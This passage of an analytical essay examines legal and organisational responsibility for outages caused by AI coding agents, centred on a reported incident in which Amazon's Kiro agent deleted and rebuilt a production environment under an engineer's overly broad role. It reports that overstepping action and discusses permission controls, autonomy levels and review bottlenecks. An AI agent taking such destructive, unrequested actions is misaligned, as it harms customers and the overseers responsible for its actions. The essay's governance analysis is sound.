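The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, and the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right because the prohibition removes a defence without making anyone automatically liable. A claimant still has to prove their case, for instance by showing a lack of ordinary care.

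Suppose a customer's files disappear when Ana's agent rebuilds an environment, and the customer sues her employer in California. The law bars the employer from arguing that the agent acted alone. The employer can still argue that the files would have vanished anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the rebuild, or that the customer was careless too. Courts will have to decide how to separate the foreseeability argument from the barred defence, because "nobody could have predicted what it would do" is close to saying that the agent acted alone.

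Amazon's public explanation for the Kiro outage would not break this rule, because AB 316 stops companies from saying that only the AI caused the harm, and Amazon said that a person caused it, not the AI. A vendor could still defend its agent in court by pointing to a customer's badly configured role, because defendants may present evidence that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore doesn't prevent moral crumple zones, and might even encourage them slightly, since a defendant who can't blame the software has more reason to blame its user.

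### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract.

The Directive hardly covers business losses, so it gives companies little way around the vendors' terms. Only natural persons can claim, so Ana's company could not. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data is also used privately. Lost profits alone are not enough for a claim.

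If a defective coding agent wiped a hobbyist's family photos, the hobbyist might have a claim, but might get nothing if they could restore the photos free from a backup. If the same agent took down a shop's order-tracking page, the shop would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The finance teams who couldn't open Cost Explorer would therefore have had no claim under the Directive for lost working time.

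### What the Tesla verdict can and can't settle

An American jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

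In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, 33 percent to Tesla, and none to Autopilot. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

The percentages of fault determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. The rest was punitive damages, for which the jury could consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

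Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak, because a company can be less at fault than a reckless driver and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Tesla did is a separate question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, filed its own brief against the verdict in July 2026.

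If a jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the engineer who used Kiro and 33 percent to Kiro's makers, Amazon would normally pay both shares, because it employs the engineer and made Kiro. An injured customer would receive the same amount however the jury divided the fault, though the split might affect Kiro's reputation.

If the user and the vendor are different companies, their contract can limit what the vendor pays, whatever share of the fault a court assigns it. Suppose Ana's employer loses $1 million in an outage, and a court puts 33 percent of the fault on the agent's vendor, making its share $330,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $24,000, the employer recovers $24,000 and bears the other $976,000. It would recover the same amount if the court found the vendor 90 percent at fault. Benavides had never agreed to a cap, because she was not Tesla's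 customer.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. Courts readily compensate people for injuries, but American negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A shop that loses sales during an outage is in a similar position. Deleted data is a harder case, since a court might treat it as damaged property.

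### Why courts have said so little

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on who must pay for an outage caused by a coding agent. The contracts probably explain much of this, since few companies will spend years in court to recover a few months' fees. A vendor can also end a small dispute by offering a refund, as Replit did.

Some disputes will also stay out of court. According to ConductAtlas, Replit's general terms have required individual arbitration since August 2026, unless the customer opts out within 30 days. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge. Under Replit's February agreement for business customers, disputes go to courts in San Francisco instead, so a business that sues over a large enough loss could still get a public ruling.

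That business would probably have to defeat the liability cap first. AWS's agreement states that some liability can't lawfully be limited, and California doesn't let companies use contracts to escape responsibility for deliberate harm. But an agent's unexpected deletion is rarely deliberate. The business would have a better chance if it could show that the vendor knew its agent deleted production systems and hid this from buyers.

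## Ways to divide responsibility after an outage involving an agent

Contracts usually settle who pays for an outage, but a company still has to decide who must explain it and who must repair what. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, a duty to carry out a task, from backward-looking responsibility, a causal link to a failure. Schemes for governing agents mostly assign forward-looking duties. After an outage, investigators can use these assignments to identify who did not carry out a duty, but only if someone had been assigned it.

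Many companies keep charts of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that these charts don't settle who owns an agent's harmful action, which may involve the model, the person who wrote the prompt, whoever maintains the agent's tools, and the manager who approved it.

### Duties for each team

Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance for companies that use agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), about a month after the Kiro outage. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA holds the companies that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. It then suggests duties for four groups:

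- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can reach.
- Product teams design, test and monitor them.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and try to break them.
- Users attend training, follow the company's policies and report problems.

None of the four lists includes checking existing roles before agents inherit them. A leader could assume the cybersecurity team would do this, while that team assumed it was up to whoever built the agent. Elsewhere, IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. It also suggests that people shouldn't give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. That limit would not have prevented the December deletion, because the engineer's own role was too broad.

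In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates office software, scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords on its own, needs an engineer's approval for harder repairs, and never touches production deployments or permissions. Whoever puts a request in the wrong category has made an identifiable mistake. The drawback is that engineers must do all the production work themselves.

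### Controls for each level of autonomy

In November 2025, a few weeks before the outage, AWS published its own guidance, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts agents into four levels by what they are allowed to do and how freely they can act without a person. At the first level, Ana's agent could only read the order-tracking page's status. At the second, it could propose a rebuild and wait for her approval. At the third, she would start the agent and it could rebuild the page without asking. At the fourth, it could notice the errors and start work by itself.

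Kiro's default, as Amazon described it, resembles the second level. The employees' phrase "without intervention" suggests the third level, where AWS recommends authenticating the agent as well as the user. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. If they were right, AWS may not have been following the advice it had given customers a few weeks earlier. That is a short time for a large company to change how it manages permissions, but AWS's security staff had already identified the problem.

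AWS lists controls for each level but doesn't say who is responsible for them. It also doesn't say who decides an agent's level, or who is responsible if an engineer moves an agent up a level by changing a setting.

### A named person for each agent

Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities, Entra Agent ID, requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee usually becomes the sponsor automatically.

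A sponsor can disable the agent but can't change its technical settings. A technical owner can change them, but Microsoft doesn't require an agent to have one. A company could therefore have someone accountable for an agent but nobody assigned to configure it. A group can also be a sponsor. Every member then has the same rights, and each may expect another to act.

The rule covers only agents with their own identities. Kiro reportedly ran under the engineer's role, so a similar rule at Amazon might not have given it a sponsor.

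### Authority and understanding in the same person

Naming someone as responsible helps little if that person can't understand what they approve. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that responsibility for a decision requires both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision takes effect and nobody had both.

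Romanchuk and Bondar expect review to stop working when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. Suppose Omar needs ten minutes to check a request and has four hours. He can check 24 requests, but his manager expects 40. He has the authority to approve all 40 but not enough time to understand them all. More automated tests may not help, because Omar may look at the passed tests instead of the commands. Romanchuk and Bondar present an argument without measurements, so they can't say at what workload review stops working.

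One option is to make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes, or for the system that produces them. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) describes a suitable role, the "responsibility anchor", which is a person or post with formal authority to accept or refuse the remaining risk. An agent can't accept that risk, even if it carries out the work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that when agents pass work to other agents, an agent at set points in the chain must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. The first option works only if a company takes on that liability for the agent. The second would have paused Kiro before the deletion, but the engineer would then have had to judge the request. The paper also warns against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability.

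*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a much simpler rule, which gives the end user "final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". The rule always assigns responsibility, but in the December outage the "end user" could mean either the engineer or Amazon.

### Who could have done what in December

Romanchuk and Bondar's test is the most workable for the Kiro case if it is also applied to the earlier decisions that allowed the deletion. Applied only to the deletion, it could leave nobody responsible, since the engineer may not have understood what the role allowed. The people who made the earlier decisions may have had the authority and time to make them well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises companies to assign responsibility only where control exists.

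The table applies the test to each of those decisions. "(U)" marks every cell that rests on facts Amazon has not published.

| | Controlled | Could have known | Could have changed | Should now repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who started Kiro | The task, and perhaps the choice of role (U) | That an agent may choose a drastic fix, and perhaps what the role allowed (U) | Asked for a plan first, or used a narrower role if one existed (U) | Check what a role can reach before starting an agent under it |
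| Owner of the role | Which systems the role reached and what it could delete | What the role allowed, and perhaps that agents would use it (U) | Removed production access or deletion, if other work did not need them (U) | Narrow the role and look for others like it |
| Team that let agents inherit permissions | Whether agents ran under engineers' roles, if one team decided this (U) | That AWS was advising customers to authenticate autonomous agents | Given Kiro its own role, without the right to delete production systems | Give agents separate roles that block such deletions |
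| Kiro's developers | How Kiro chooses commands, and when it asks by default | How often Kiro had chosen needless deletions before (U) | Made Kiro ask before every deletion, if it did not already (U) | Test how often Kiro deletes something when a smaller repair would do |
| Management | The push to use Kiro, and the rules on second approvals | That agents were changing production without a second approval (U) | Required that approval before promoting Kiro | Name someone who can refuse the risk of using agents in production |

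Nine of the 20 cells depend on unpublished facts. Three of those are in the engineer's row, more than in any other, yet "user error" implies that the engineer was at fault. Companies publish details of their products and policies but rarely what one employee knew, so these gaps aren't evidence that the engineer was careful. They do mean that outsiders have better grounds to criticise the inherited permissions and the missing second approval than to criticise the engineer.

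The engineer may also have been the owner of the role, in which case both rows apply to the same person.

Amazon may already have made some of these repairs, since it says it added numerous safeguards and only two, peer review and staff training, are public. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a reviewer can record a rejection while the system still lets the action proceed. To prevent this, Amazon's peer-review rule would need to block a deletion until the reviewer agrees. AWS similarly recommends fixed controls outside the agent that a manipulated model can't bypass.

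### Who should establish the facts

Amazon holds the evidence needed to fill in the marked cells. It says it reviews incidents through its Correction of Error process regardless of their effect on customers, so its staff may know most of the answers. But in its own postmortem, a company chooses the investigators, controls the evidence and decides what to publish. That is reasonable for repairing a system, but much less reasonable when the company is publicly disputing the cause.

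Amazon's account of the Kiro outage is a few paragraphs long. In aviation, by contrast, an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates every civil accident in the United States, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. After an Army helicopter and an American Airlines plane collided in January 2025, the NTSB issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, according to a 2026 NTSB statement. By March 2026, members of Congress were revising a bill to carry out those recommendations.

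Investigators of agent outages would also need different evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group causes into the agent's design, its circumstances and its errors in doing the task. For Kiro, these might be a tendency to choose deletions, a role with overly broad permissions, and a misreading of "resolve an issue". They want companies to keep activity logs, system documents and details of the agent's tools, and to give them on request to investigators testing such explanations.

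Those records might still not show whether people did their duties. *Where Accountability Lives* compares the documentation of four coding tools with their vendors' terms and finds no record that would show that a user did the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change.

The United States briefly had something close to an independent investigator for cloud companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that a break-in to Microsoft's Exchange Online was preventable. But the board reviewed security incidents, not ordinary outages, and could not force companies to hand over evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

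The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has proposed that Congress create a national system for reporting AI incidents. The Federation considers existing public databases too limited in scope and reliability for government use. A reporting system would reveal patterns across failures, but someone would still have to investigate each disputed case.

### Existing duties to report outages

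Some companies must already report outages to regulators. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires a bank to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The bank must later send a final report with a root-cause analysis.

Cloud providers have similar duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report with the likely root cause within a month of that notice. An outage can count as significant if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

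A 13-hour failure of Cost Explorer in Europe might have met that threshold, although a regulator might not treat one cost tool as a cloud service. The actual failure was in mainland China, so EU law did not require Amazon to report it. The reports also go to authorities, not the public. The EU's form for financial firms sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events. A bank whose agent deleted a live system would face the same argument that Amazon and its employees had when it filled in the form.

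### Cost, secrecy and candour

Independent investigation is expensive. The NTSB leads or supports investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents and needs highly specialised staff. An outage of a cost tool would not justify that effort, but a day without email for most Exchange Online users might. For smaller disputes, a company could pay an outside auditor to check a few facts, such as who set up a role and whether an approval prompt appeared.

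Companies also have good reasons to keep logs private, because the logs can contain customers' data and details that would help an attacker. That justifies limiting what investigators publish, but not preventing them from seeing the logs. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an incident report should include and what companies should keep for investigators.

The fear that engineers will become less candid is harder to answer. An engineer who speaks freely to colleagues may say little to a government investigator, especially if a customer might sue. American law reduces this risk in aviation by barring the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, which gives them some protection from penalties.

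Investigators can learn much of what an agent did from its logs, even when staff are afraid to speak. But the logs don't record what the engineer believed about the role, and in the Kiro case much of the engineer's blame depends on that belief. An investigation that makes engineers afraid to speak might therefore document the agent's commands well but leave it unclear whether anyone was at fault.
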